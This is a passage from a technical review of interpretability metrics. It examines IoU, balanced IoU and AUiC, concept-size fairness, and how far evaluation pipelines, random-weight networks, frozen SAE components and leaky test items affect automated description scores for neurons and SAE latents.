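With $v = 0.5$, the stability is 0.63. Squaring every activation changes $v$ to 0.25 and raises the stability to 0.81, while taking square roots lowers it from 0.63 to 0.47. Halving every activation while keeping the thresholds between 0 and 1 lowers it from 0.63 to 0.21. AUiC is 1 in every case.

Some of the score's dependence on activation values is intended. The score is supposed to show whether a channel responds weakly to other things, and squaring the activations makes weak responses weaker relative to strong ones. But halving all the activations shouldn't change the score, because the next layer can undo it. Rescaling each channel to range from 0 to 1 would remove this dependence on scale, although a single extreme value would then affect the result.

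### Resolution, width and sparsity

An architecture can affect scores even if the metric passes every column of the table, for example through the size of the activation map. Suppose each position covers a square 32 pixels wide, and a square object 16 pixels wide lies inside one of these squares. If researchers enlarge the map by copying each value over its square, the best possible IoU is 256/1,024, or 0.25. A network whose positions cover 8 pixels can reach 1 if the object lines up with the grid. Bilinear interpolation relaxes this limit because a high threshold can shrink the active patch, but the patch may still not be centred on the object.

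The bottlenecks that Losch and colleagues inserted don't change the size of the activation map, so resolution can't explain their advantage over the original layer at the same position. To compare networks, researchers could reduce each label mask to the resolution of each network's map, enlarge it again and score it as if it were a channel. The result would approximate the highest score a channel could reach for that network and concept.

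Width also matters, because channels that match nothing lower an average such as AUiC. Looking only at the best 20 channels of each layer, as Losch and colleagues did in their pictures, favours wide layers instead. The best 20 of 4,096 are selected much more strictly than the best 20 of 50, which raises their scores even if all the differences are noise. Random samples of equal size avoid this problem but show little about a layer's best channels.

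Architectures also differ in how often their units are active. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated units that match a concept perfectly, then doubled the number of labels by adding false ones. The ROC area, with activity as the truth and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.084 for units active on 10% of inputs but by only 0.0008 for units active on 0.1%. IoU fell by 0.5 in both cases. ROC area can therefore be higher for a sparse network's labels than for a dense network's, even when the same proportion of each is wrong.

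### How much the evaluation pipeline matters

Researchers' evaluation choices may affect description scores more than the architecture does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this on SAEs trained on the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The study used simulation, detection and fuzzing, and added a score called purity. To compute purity, a language model judges which texts express the described concept, and the score is the area under the precision-recall curve when the texts are ranked by the latent's activations.

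The study changed one thing at a time:

- **Corpus:** four sources of text, namely the Pile (the SAEs' training data), C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random sets of ten texts, taken from the 100 that most activate the latent.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini as the model that writes the descriptions.
- **Phrasing:** three paraphrases of each description.
- **Architecture:** three SAE designs, called standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which differ in how they enforce sparsity or organise their latents.

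Gemini Flash judged every description, and each condition had 100 to 267 latents. To measure reliability, the study used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that each latent keeps its score when the condition changes. Values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table lists the Pythia value first and the Apertus value second.

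| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Phrasing | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection is the most reliable overall, but no metric is reliable when the corpus or the draw changes. Simulation and purity are especially sensitive to the draw. Fuzzing does poorly in every row, even when only the wording changes, although it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. The good results for paraphrases may be too favourable, because the same model wrote the paraphrases and judged them.

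The study also estimated how much each choice contributes to the total variance. Together, the four pipeline choices accounted for more of the variance than architecture did, for every metric on both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% and architecture for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounted for 67% on Pythia and 62% on Apertus. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. The study describes these estimates as approximate because it didn't test every combination of choices. The published formula also omits terms for phrasing and leftover noise.

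The results are a serious problem for anyone who selects individual latents. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets would. But part of this instability comes from small tests, and more texts per latent would reduce it. Detection used ten activating and ten other texts per latent, so if the judge is right 70% of the time on both kinds, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.10.

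The threat to comparisons between architectures is less clear, because they usually average scores over many latents. Averaging over 250 latents cuts independent noise by a factor of about 16. Mean scores in the study were stable in most conditions. Across the four corpora on Pythia, mean detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688, though mean simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. A change of draw may therefore have little effect on a comparison of averages, but a change of corpus can have a large one.

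On Pythia, the largest difference between architectures was 0.44 standard deviations, between the Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation. With 250 latents in each group, the standard error would be about 0.09, so random variation between latents is unlikely to explain the difference. But the same pair differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing and 0.10 on purity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared the architectures on one corpus with the rest of the pipeline fixed, so it doesn't show whether a different pipeline would change their order, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know.

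Activation thresholds are hard to apply consistently across models because activations can differ greatly in scale. One study counted a latent as active if its highest value exceeded 0.1 on Pythia or 100 on Apertus. A cutoff can also determine which latents get a score. Requiring ten activating texts in a corpus instead of one would have removed 45% of the latents on Pythia and 51% on Apertus.

### Experiments that could settle the question

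The easiest test needs only one network. Researchers could randomly rescale and shift each channel, adjust the next layer to compensate, and check that the network's outputs stay the same. Any change in an interpretability score would then come from a fault in the metric or its code. The table above predicts most of the results, but the test would also catch errors in how the code handles ties or enlarges maps.

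Researchers could isolate the effect of the threshold in the 4-against-20 comparison by converting continuous channel outputs to 0 and 1 at a known cutoff. They would score the converted channels with a fixed share and with a threshold chosen on separate images, using the same measure and pass mark. The correct score is already known because it is the original channel's score at that cutoff.

Comparing architectures requires several training runs of each, since networks with the same design also differ by chance. Every run needs scores on several corpora, draws and explainers. If one architecture leads in nearly every combination, its lead holds even though the pipeline accounts for a larger share of the variance. If the leader changes with the corpus, researchers should report a separate ranking for each corpus.

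## Whether large and small concepts are scored fairly

Losch and colleagues' third criterion is that a metric must favour neither large concepts nor small ones. Checking this means comparing a channel for a large concept with a channel for a small one, where both match their concepts equally well. But "equally well" can be defined in more than one way, and a metric that is fair under one definition can be unfair under another.

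### Two meanings of "equally well"

Suppose one concept covers 1% of pixels and another covers 40%, and each has a channel that is active on half of the concept's pixels (a recall of 0.5). Two natural ways to equate the channels' mistakes are to give both the same false-alarm rate (the share of pixels outside the concept that activate the channel) and to give both the same precision.

| | Recall 0.5, false-alarm rate 0.05: 1% concept | Same: 40% concept | Recall 0.5, precision 0.5: 1% concept | Same: 40% concept |
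|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Balanced IoU | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Correlation (activity as 0 or 1) | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Balanced accuracy here is the mean of recall and the share of concept-free pixels on which the channel is inactive. It treats the large and small concepts alike when their false-alarm rates are equal, and IoU treats them alike when their precision is equal. Balanced IoU and correlation both favour the large concept at equal false-alarm rates and the small one at equal precision.

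A cleverer formula can't solve this. With concept size $p$, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

A metric that is fair in the first sense can depend only on recall $r$ and the false-alarm rate $f$, and one that is fair in the second sense can depend only on $r$ and precision. For a given recall, any two false-alarm rates between 0 and 1 give the same precision for some pair of concept sizes. A metric that is fair in both senses must therefore score both rates the same, so it can depend only on recall. Recall is useless on its own, because a channel that is active everywhere has a recall of 1.

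### Which comparison to use

The case for equal false-alarm rates is that concept size depends partly on the probing dataset. The first two columns of the table could describe a single channel on two sets of photographs, one in which cars fill 40% of the pixels and one in which they fill 1%. If the channel's response to cars and its response to other things don't change between the sets, its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, but its IoU drops from 0.47 to 0.08. Someone who wants to know what the network has learned wouldn't want the score to depend so heavily on the choice of photographs.

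But precision matters to someone who uses the channel's label to read its activity. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, 91% of the pixels where the rare concept's channel is active don't contain the concept, compared with 13% for the other channel. The gap in IoU reflects a real difference in how far a reader can trust the label on that dataset.

Equal precision has its own weakness, because a precision of 0.5 is much further above chance for the rare concept. An unrelated channel would have a precision of 0.01 for the 1% concept and 0.40 for the 40% concept, so 0.5 is 50 times chance for the first and 1.25 times chance for the second. Both concepts have an IoU of 0.33, but the chance IoU is 0.005 for the small concept and 0.25 for the large one. If IoU is rescaled so that chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1, the small concept scores 0.33 and the large one 0.11. Correlation and balanced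 IoU also rank the small concept higher.

The equal IoU scores therefore reasonably reflect how reliable the two labels are, but they are misleading as evidence that the network has learned the two concepts equally well. Comparisons between layers or training methods usually concern learning, so a score that accounts for chance seems better for them.

### What balancing IoU changes

Losch and colleagues introduced balanced IoU because the same two pixel errors give an IoU of 0.33 for a two-pixel concept and 0.99 for a 200-pixel one. Balancing doesn't remove this difference. In a 10,000-pixel image, it raises the scores to 0.67 and 0.995, which halves the gap, but AUiC's rescaling then returns them to 0.33 and 0.99.

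The closed form of AUiC shows why. Let $e = n_{10}+n_{01}$ be the number of errors, and measure all four cells as shares of the pixels, so that they sum to 1. A channel's contribution, before the cutoff at 0, is

$$2B-1 = \text{IoU} - \frac{e}{1-n_{11}}$$

If the concept is rare and the channel is rarely active, errors can cover only a small fraction of the image, so the last term is close to zero, as in the earlier 10,000-pixel example. For the 40% concept with a precision and recall of 0.5, the term is 0.50, and the channel contributes nothing.

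Balancing therefore barely changes the scores of small concepts and lowers those of large ones, but not by enough to equalise scores at the same false-alarm rate. The contributions in the first comparison are 0.03 and 0.18, a ratio of six to one, compared with about five and a half to one for plain IoU.

Balancing does solve a serious problem with searching for the best threshold. At a low enough threshold, a channel is active on every pixel, and its IoU with any concept equals the concept size. Under plain IoU, every channel would therefore score at least 0.40 for a concept that covers 40% of pixels, which is higher than the 0.33 for a genuine match with the rare concept. Balanced IoU gives the always-active channel only half the concept size, or 0.20, which is lower than the score for the genuine match.

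A smaller bias in the opposite direction favors rare concepts. At a high enough threshold, the channel is silent, and its balanced IoU is $(1-p)/2$, which is 0.495 for the 1% concept and 0.30 for the 40% concept. A channel related to the large concept, with a balanced IoU of 0.42 for it, would then get the rare concept as its label because 0.495 is higher. AUiC excludes these scores because they are below 0.5, but anyone who reads the labels should also disregard any label based on them.

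### The ceiling from a fixed activation share

Network Dissection has a different size problem because it fixes the share of active pixels. If a channel is active on a share $q$ and the concept covers a share $p$, the overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two and the union can't be less than the larger:

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

With the top 0.5% of pixels active, the limits are:

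| Concept size | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.0125 |

The scale favours concepts that cover about 0.5% of pixels over larger and smaller ones. A concept that covers more than 12.5% can't pass the 0.04 threshold even if every active pixel belongs to it. The buses and aeroplanes that reached IoUs above 0.25 must cover between about 0.125% and 2% of the pixels used to score them.

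These limits are approximate. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on the whole dataset but compute the IoU only on images with labels in the concept's category, where the channel may be active on more or less than 0.5% of pixels. Enlarging the activation map also slightly changes the share of active pixels.

The limit is most reliable for colours, because every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names. An average colour covers about 9% of pixels, so its highest possible IoU is 0.055, barely above the pass mark of 0.04. To pass, a channel needs a precision of 0.74 for an average colour, about ten times the 0.08 it needs for a concept that covers 0.5% of pixels.

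This also helps explain why Zhou and colleagues found more matches with colours when they made more pixels active. When 4% of pixels are active, the highest possible IoU for an average colour rises to 0.44, while the highest for a concept that covers 0.5% of pixels falls from 1 to 0.125. Choosing 0.5% as the share of active pixels therefore partly determines whether a layer seems to detect colours or objects.

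Losch and colleagues say that Network Dissection adjusted its threshold by hand to make IoU unbiased, and they doubt that this works for outputs that aren't normally distributed. The ceiling shows a more basic problem, because no single share can suit concepts of all sizes, however the outputs are distributed.

### Channels with known concepts

The main evidence for balanced IoU comes from channels that Losch and colleagues had trained on specific concepts, so they knew the right labels. The channels belong to the supervised bottleneck in PSPNet, placed after the pyramid module. The table gives the two highest-scoring Broden concepts for each channel under each measure:

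| Trained on | Highest plain IoU | Highest balanced IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Person's hair | torso (0.07), painted (0.06) | person (0.57), hair (0.55) |
| Lampshade | painted (0.07), brown (0.06) | shade (0.58), lamp (0.53) |
| Person's foot | torso (0.07), black (0.05) | person (0.53), foot (0.53) |
| Wood | brown (0.07), painted (0.07) | wood (0.53), floor (0.52) |

Plain IoU never ranks the trained concept among the top two, while balanced IoU always does. Plain IoU's wrong labels are mostly colours and surfaces that cover large areas. "Painted" covers an average of 1,087.5 pixels per image, nearly 12 times as many as "hair", which covers 93.8. The paper doesn't give the image size for these counts, so they can't be converted into concept sizes.

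Only two of the four channels in the table, lampshade and wood, clearly get the right label. AUiC keeps only the highest-scoring concept for each channel. For the hair channel that is "person", which is too broad, and for the foot channel "person" and "foot" tie to two decimal places. The table leaves out the other 66 of the 70 channels, and the paper doesn't report how many of those got the right label.

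The two measures also seem to use different thresholds. Since the IoU for the concept's absence can't exceed 1, a balanced IoU of $B$ implies a plain IoU of at least $2B-1$. The lampshade channel has a balanced IoU of 0.58 with "shade", so its plain IoU at that threshold must be about 0.16 or higher. Yet the highest plain IoU in the table for this channel is 0.07, for "painted". If both measures follow the published formulas on the same images, the plain IoUs must come from other thresholds, which the paper doesn't specify. The comparison therefore shows that the whole method gives better labels for these four channels, but not how much of the improvement comes from balancing.

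### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A label is too broad if it covers many places where the unit is inactive, as "person" does for the hair channel, and too narrow if it leaves out many places where the unit is active. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real failures of explanation take one of these forms. For example, "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds, and a label is too narrow if it names only one of several unrelated things a neuron responds to.

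In the earlier example of a neuron that is active on three pets among six animals, IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. Balanced IoU also ranks "pet" first, with 0.71 for "dog", 0.47 for "cat" and 0.25 for "animal". Both measures therefore score the correct label above the narrower and broader ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests that need no knowledge of what the concepts mean. Both start with a unit and its correct concept:

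- The missing-labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with probability 0.5, which makes the concept too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds false labels at random until the concept is about twice its original size, which makes it too broad.

The score should fall in both cases. After rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1, they counted the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share is above 90% in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

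The real units came from eight setups, including output neurons, hidden neurons, units trained to detect bird attributes and the output neurons of GPT-2 models. Hidden neurons have no known concept, so the concept with the highest IoU at the top 0.5% was treated as correct. The simulated units are ideal, meaning they are active exactly where the concept is present. They cover five concept sizes, from about 50% of inputs down to 0.01%.

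The table shows the average share of units whose score fell, first for real units and then for ideal ones. Precision and recall are used here in their usual sense for detectors, and the paper swaps the two names.

| Metric | Missing labels (real / ideal) | Extra labels (real / ideal) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% | passes |
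| Precision-recall area, activity as truth | 95.6% / 100% | 99.5% / 100% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | passes |
| Precision-recall area, concept as truth | 99.2% / 100% | 95.6% / 89.5% | inconclusive |
| Precision | 98.7% / 100% | 0% / 0% | misses broad labels |
| ROC area, activity as truth | 95.0% / 100% | 59.2% / 60% | misses broad labels |
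| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% / 100% | 60.3% / 43.6% | misses broad labels |
| Recall | 45.7% / 0% | 99.8% / 100% | misses narrow labels |
| ROC area, concept as truth | 52.8% / 60% | 100% / 100% | misses narrow labels |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% / 60% | 99.3% / 100% | misses narrow labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8% / 60% | 70.4% / 69.7% | fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% / 67.2% | 49.2% / 44.1% | fails both |

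Of the 18 metrics, five pass, eleven fail at least one test, and two have inconclusive results. Deleting labels at random leaves recall unchanged on average, so by chance it falls slightly for about half the units. Recall's 45.7% therefore doesn't mean that it detects narrow labels almost half the time.

The verdicts are based on averages, which hide some failures. For the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, only 56.8% of IoU and F1 scores fell in the missing-labels test, compared with 84.4% for the area under the precision-recall curve with activity as truth. Correlation and cosine similarity stayed above 90% in all eight setups. The weak result for IoU may come from the activation threshold. If a channel is active in far fewer places than the concept covers, the concept makes up nearly all of the union, so IoU nearly equals recall and barely changes when labels are missing.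 Network Dissection's fixed 0.5% threshold would cause the same problem for large concepts.

Random deletions and additions imitate real mistakes only crudely, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet model with real broader and narrower categories from the WordNet hierarchy. Some percentages changed considerably. For example, when activity was treated as the truth, the area under the ROC curve fell for 17% of units with random extra labels and for 52% with real broader categories. But the five passing metrics all stayed at or above 90% in both tests, and none of the failing metrics rose above 90% in both.

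### Why rare concepts cause most failures

For ideal units, the drops have simple formulas that show how the failures depend on concept size. Oikarinen and colleagues derived these formulas for several metrics but didn't test balanced IoU. The last row below gives the same calculation for balanced IoU.

| Metric | Drop with half the labels deleted | Drop with labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | $1/2$ | $0$ |
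| Recall | $0$ | $1/2$ |
| IoU | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| F1 | $1/3$ | $1/3$ |
| Accuracy | $p/2$ | $p$ |
| Balanced accuracy, concept as truth | $\frac{p}{2(2-p)}$ | $1/4$ |
| Balanced accuracy, activity as truth | $1/4$ | $\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$ |
| Balanced IoU | $\frac14+\frac{p}{2(2-p)}$ | $\frac14+\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$ |

If the drop in a metric's score shrinks with $p$, the fraction of inputs the concept covers, it becomes too small to notice for a rare enough concept. Doubling the number of inputs labeled with a concept lowers accuracy by 0.1 if the concept covers 10% of inputs, but by only 0.0001 if it covers 0.01%. The drop is so small for the rare concept because nearly all inputs neither activate the unit nor carry the concept, and accuracy counts them as correct.

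Balanced IoU avoids this. For a rare concept, deleting half the labels leaves the IoU for the concept at 0.5 and the IoU for its absence near 1, so the score falls from 1 to about 0.75. Doubling the labels has nearly the same effect. The drop is at least 0.25 at every concept size, so balanced IoU would pass both ideal tests. How it performs on real units is unknown, particularly with AUiC's searched thresholds, which could adapt to the altered labels and make the drop smaller.

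Results on real units fit the same explanation. Each bird attribute appears in at least 5% of images, while a single ImageNet class appears in 0.1%. In the extra-labels test, the area under the ROC curve, computed with unit activity as the ground truth, fell for at least 90% of the bird units but only 30% of the ImageNet output neurons. In the missing-labels test, the area computed with the concept as the ground truth fell for all of the bird units but only 21% of the ImageNet output neurons.

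One metric, the area under the precision-recall curve with the concept as truth, has the opposite weakness. It works for rare concepts but fails the extra-labels test when the concept covers half of all inputs. Doubling the labels then marks almost every input as containing the concept, so any ranking of the inputs has a precision close to 1.

The missing-labels test also conflicts with the first meaning of fairness. When half of a concept's labels disappear, an ideal unit still has a recall of 1, and its false-alarm rate is only $p/(2-p)$. For a concept that covers 0.1% of inputs, this is 0.0005. Any score that depends only on recall and the false-alarm rate, and changes smoothly with them, must stay close to its maximum, as the ROC area and balanced accuracy do when the concept is treated as truth. So a researcher who requires equal scores at equal false-alarm rates must accept that the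 metric won't detect narrow labels for very rare concepts.

IoU avoids the conflict because deleting half the labels cuts precision to 0.5 at every concept size. But a metric can pass both tests and still be unfair to concepts of different sizes. Correlation passes both, yet when two channels have the same precision and recall, it scores the one for the small concept 0.49 and the one for the large concept 0.17.

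### Samples and generated images

The choice of inputs can reintroduce the problem even with a metric that passes. Correlation fails the extra-labels test when researchers compute it on a unit's top inputs plus a few random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. The top inputs for an ideal unit all carry the correct concept, so a false label can lower the score only if it lands on one of the 25 random inputs. If the false labels cover a share $p$ of all inputs, the probability of this is

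$$1-(1-p)^{25}$$

This is 93% for a concept that covers 10% of inputs, 22% for one that covers 1% and 2.5% for one that covers 0.1%. The measured shares of units whose score fell were 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7%, so the sampling explains almost all of the failure. Researchers can still oversample the active inputs if they weight the sample to correct for it, but a sample this small would often contain no input that exposes a broad label.

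Methods that use generated images, such as CoSy, also start with missing labels, because they count every ordinary image as lacking the concept, even those that contain it.

Suppose a channel detects its concept perfectly, and a test uses 50 generated images of the concept and 1,000 ordinary images labelled as not containing it. If the concept is rare and appears in one ordinary image, the IoU is 50/51, or 0.98. If it is common and appears in 100 of them, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. The detector of the common concept scores lower only because more of the images containing its concept are mislabelled. The ROC area, with the concept labels as truth, falls only from 0.9995 to 0.95.

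This explains why evaluations with generated images tend to use metrics that fail the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this insensitivity desirable with such labels, but it also prevents the evaluation from detecting descriptions that are too narrow. As one remedy, they suggest having another model label every image, including the ordinary ones. This would solve the problem of missing labels, but that model's mistakes would affect the scores.

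Another remedy is to combine two metrics with opposite weaknesses, as F1 does with precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tried the harmonic mean of two versions of balanced accuracy, one treating the concept as truth and the other treating activity as truth. This combination passed the ideal tests, and its score fell for at least 90.7% of units in the two real setups. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 400 broader categories, it scored 0.89 at separating correct from incorrect labels, compared with 0.94 for correlation. It still needs complete labels, so it doesn't by itself make generated images a sound source of those labels.

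### What would settle the choice

Part of the disagreement is empirical. Losch and colleagues could score all 70 supervised channels with both plain and balanced IoU, using thresholds that keep a fixed share of pixels active and then searched thresholds. If they reported how often each of the four combinations recovers the trained concept, grouped by concept size, readers could separate the effect of balancing from the effect of the threshold. Readers could also see whether balanced IoU often gives a broader label the higher score, as it did for the hair channel.

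A second experiment could test how much the mix of images affects IoU comparisons between layers. Researchers could keep two layers fixed and remove images from the probing dataset until a common concept becomes rare. If the layers' ranking reverses while recall and false-alarm rates barely change, IoU is a poor basis for claims about the networks. If the ranking holds across many such changes, IoU's dependence on concept size matters much less for comparing layers than for comparing channels.

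Researchers can't use human studies to choose between the two meanings of fairness without first deciding what people should be able to do. The psychophysical task resembles an ROC area because its chance level doesn't depend on how rare the activity is. Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top images measures precision instead. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, most existing human studies take this second approach, and they knew of none that used a metric that passes both of their tests.

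A study of how people use labels should start from a task, such as finding every wheel in a set of street scenes or deciding whether to trust a channel that signals a pedestrian. Finding every wheel depends on missed wheels as well as false alarms. Trusting the pedestrian channel depends mainly on its precision when pedestrians appear as often as they do in practice. Until such studies exist, publishing the concept size, precision and recall beside each score would let readers compare channels by precision or by false-alarm rate, which can be calculated from those three numbers.

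## Whether a high score must reflect training and influence on the output

The three criteria from 2021 concern the scale of a score, the network's architecture and the size of concepts. A metric could satisfy all three and still give high scores to a network that has learned nothing, or to a channel that the later layers do not use. Researchers have since added the requirements that an untrained network should score low and that a unit's score should track the unit's effect on the network's output.

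### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They used three random versions:

- the model's own weights from before its training began
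- new random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same new weights, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

One control kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so repeated tokens no longer shared a vector. A description of a latent should then be useless for predicting its activity.

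Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and judge descriptions of them. In the largest model, the ROC curves for fuzzing overlapped for the trained and random versions, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores differ between trained and random one-layer models. Samples of 100 latents are too small to rule out modest differences, and Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. The results are therefore good evidence that the scores are similar, but weaker evidence that they are equal.

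The latents themselves look quite different. One latent from a random network was active on "trainers", whether the word meant coaches, training devices or shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Both respond to a token regardless of its meaning.

Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

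$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is 0 for a latent active on a single token and $\log 8$ (2.08) for one spread evenly over eight. It rose through the layers of the trained models but generally stayed lower in the random versions. The control had the highest entropy because its latents had no consistent trigger, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Some latents from the trained model combined high entropy with a high fuzzing score, which is a more telling sign. In the random versions, latents spread over more tokens tended to have worse scores.

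### A failed metric or a wrong inference

These results can be interpreted in two ways. The metric may have failed, because people use it to find out what a network has learned, and it doesn't distinguish networks that have learned from those that haven't. Or the metric may correctly measure how interpretable the latents are, and the only mistake is to infer from this that they reflect learned computation.

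The second reading needs an explanation of how a random network comes to have interpretable latents. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$ outputs

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The layer changes the directions but not the sparse list $z$, so an SAE may be able to recover the same features before and after it. Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a random two-layer network. SAEs could represent the output more sparsely than the input, even when the input was unstructured noise. A random network may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues do not establish which effect matters more in Pythia.

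For description scores, the second reading seems more convincing. The description "trainers" does predict when that latent is active, and the control shows that the score drops when there is nothing consistent to describe. But a high score is evidence of what training achieved only when compared with the score of a random version of the network, just as an IoU must be compared with a chance level. The gap between trained and random networks may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, and they suggest that language is unusual because its rare tokens already correspond to concepts.

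A human study could show which reading is right. Researchers would pick latents with equal description scores from trained and random networks and ask people to predict their activity from the descriptions. The metric would be measuring interpretability correctly if people did equally well on both sets, and incorrectly if they did worse on the random network's latents.

### SAEs with frozen parts

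Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and restricted what the SAEs could learn. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. One version kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with those values at 0.8 or higher. A third version kept the encoder's directions random and learned only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

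The table shows one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score is high if changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
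|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the restricted SAEs "match" the full ones, but "surprisingly close" would be a fairer summary. The abstract uses the best restricted version for each measure, so the probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across layers, models and designs, with three training runs each, full SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

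The interpretability scores come from a single run, and they depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 against 0.90 for the full one, but its encoder was free to learn. When the encoder's directions were frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so the metric did respond when the activation patterns were mostly random. The score is computed without the decoder, so it could not show whether the decoder had learned anything.

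"Soft-frozen" also allows more learning than the name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the minimum cosine to the starting value from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that maximum from 0.6 to 0.31. With the tighter limit, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64, so the results don't depend entirely on the loose limit.

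Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The latents therefore need to be checked even when reconstruction is good.

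The most useful extension would be to run the frozen-encoder version with several seeds and report the whole distribution of description scores. If a better judge or harder test texts widened the gap between its scores and those of the full SAE, the current overlap would be due to a weakness in the test.

### Test items that give away the answer

A score can also be high because of how researchers built the test, regardless of the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026), Chen looked for simple rules that could pass description tests without using the description.

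Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, stores the results of many fuzzing tests, in which a judge decides whether the marked tokens fit a description. For 500 random latents from GPT-2 small, 91.3% of the activating texts had the strongest activation on the middle token, because the software had cut each text around that point. The rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was correct more often than the language models that had read the description. In other test sets, the number of marks or the order of the texts revealed the correct answer.

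| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | middle token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL | predict activity on the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

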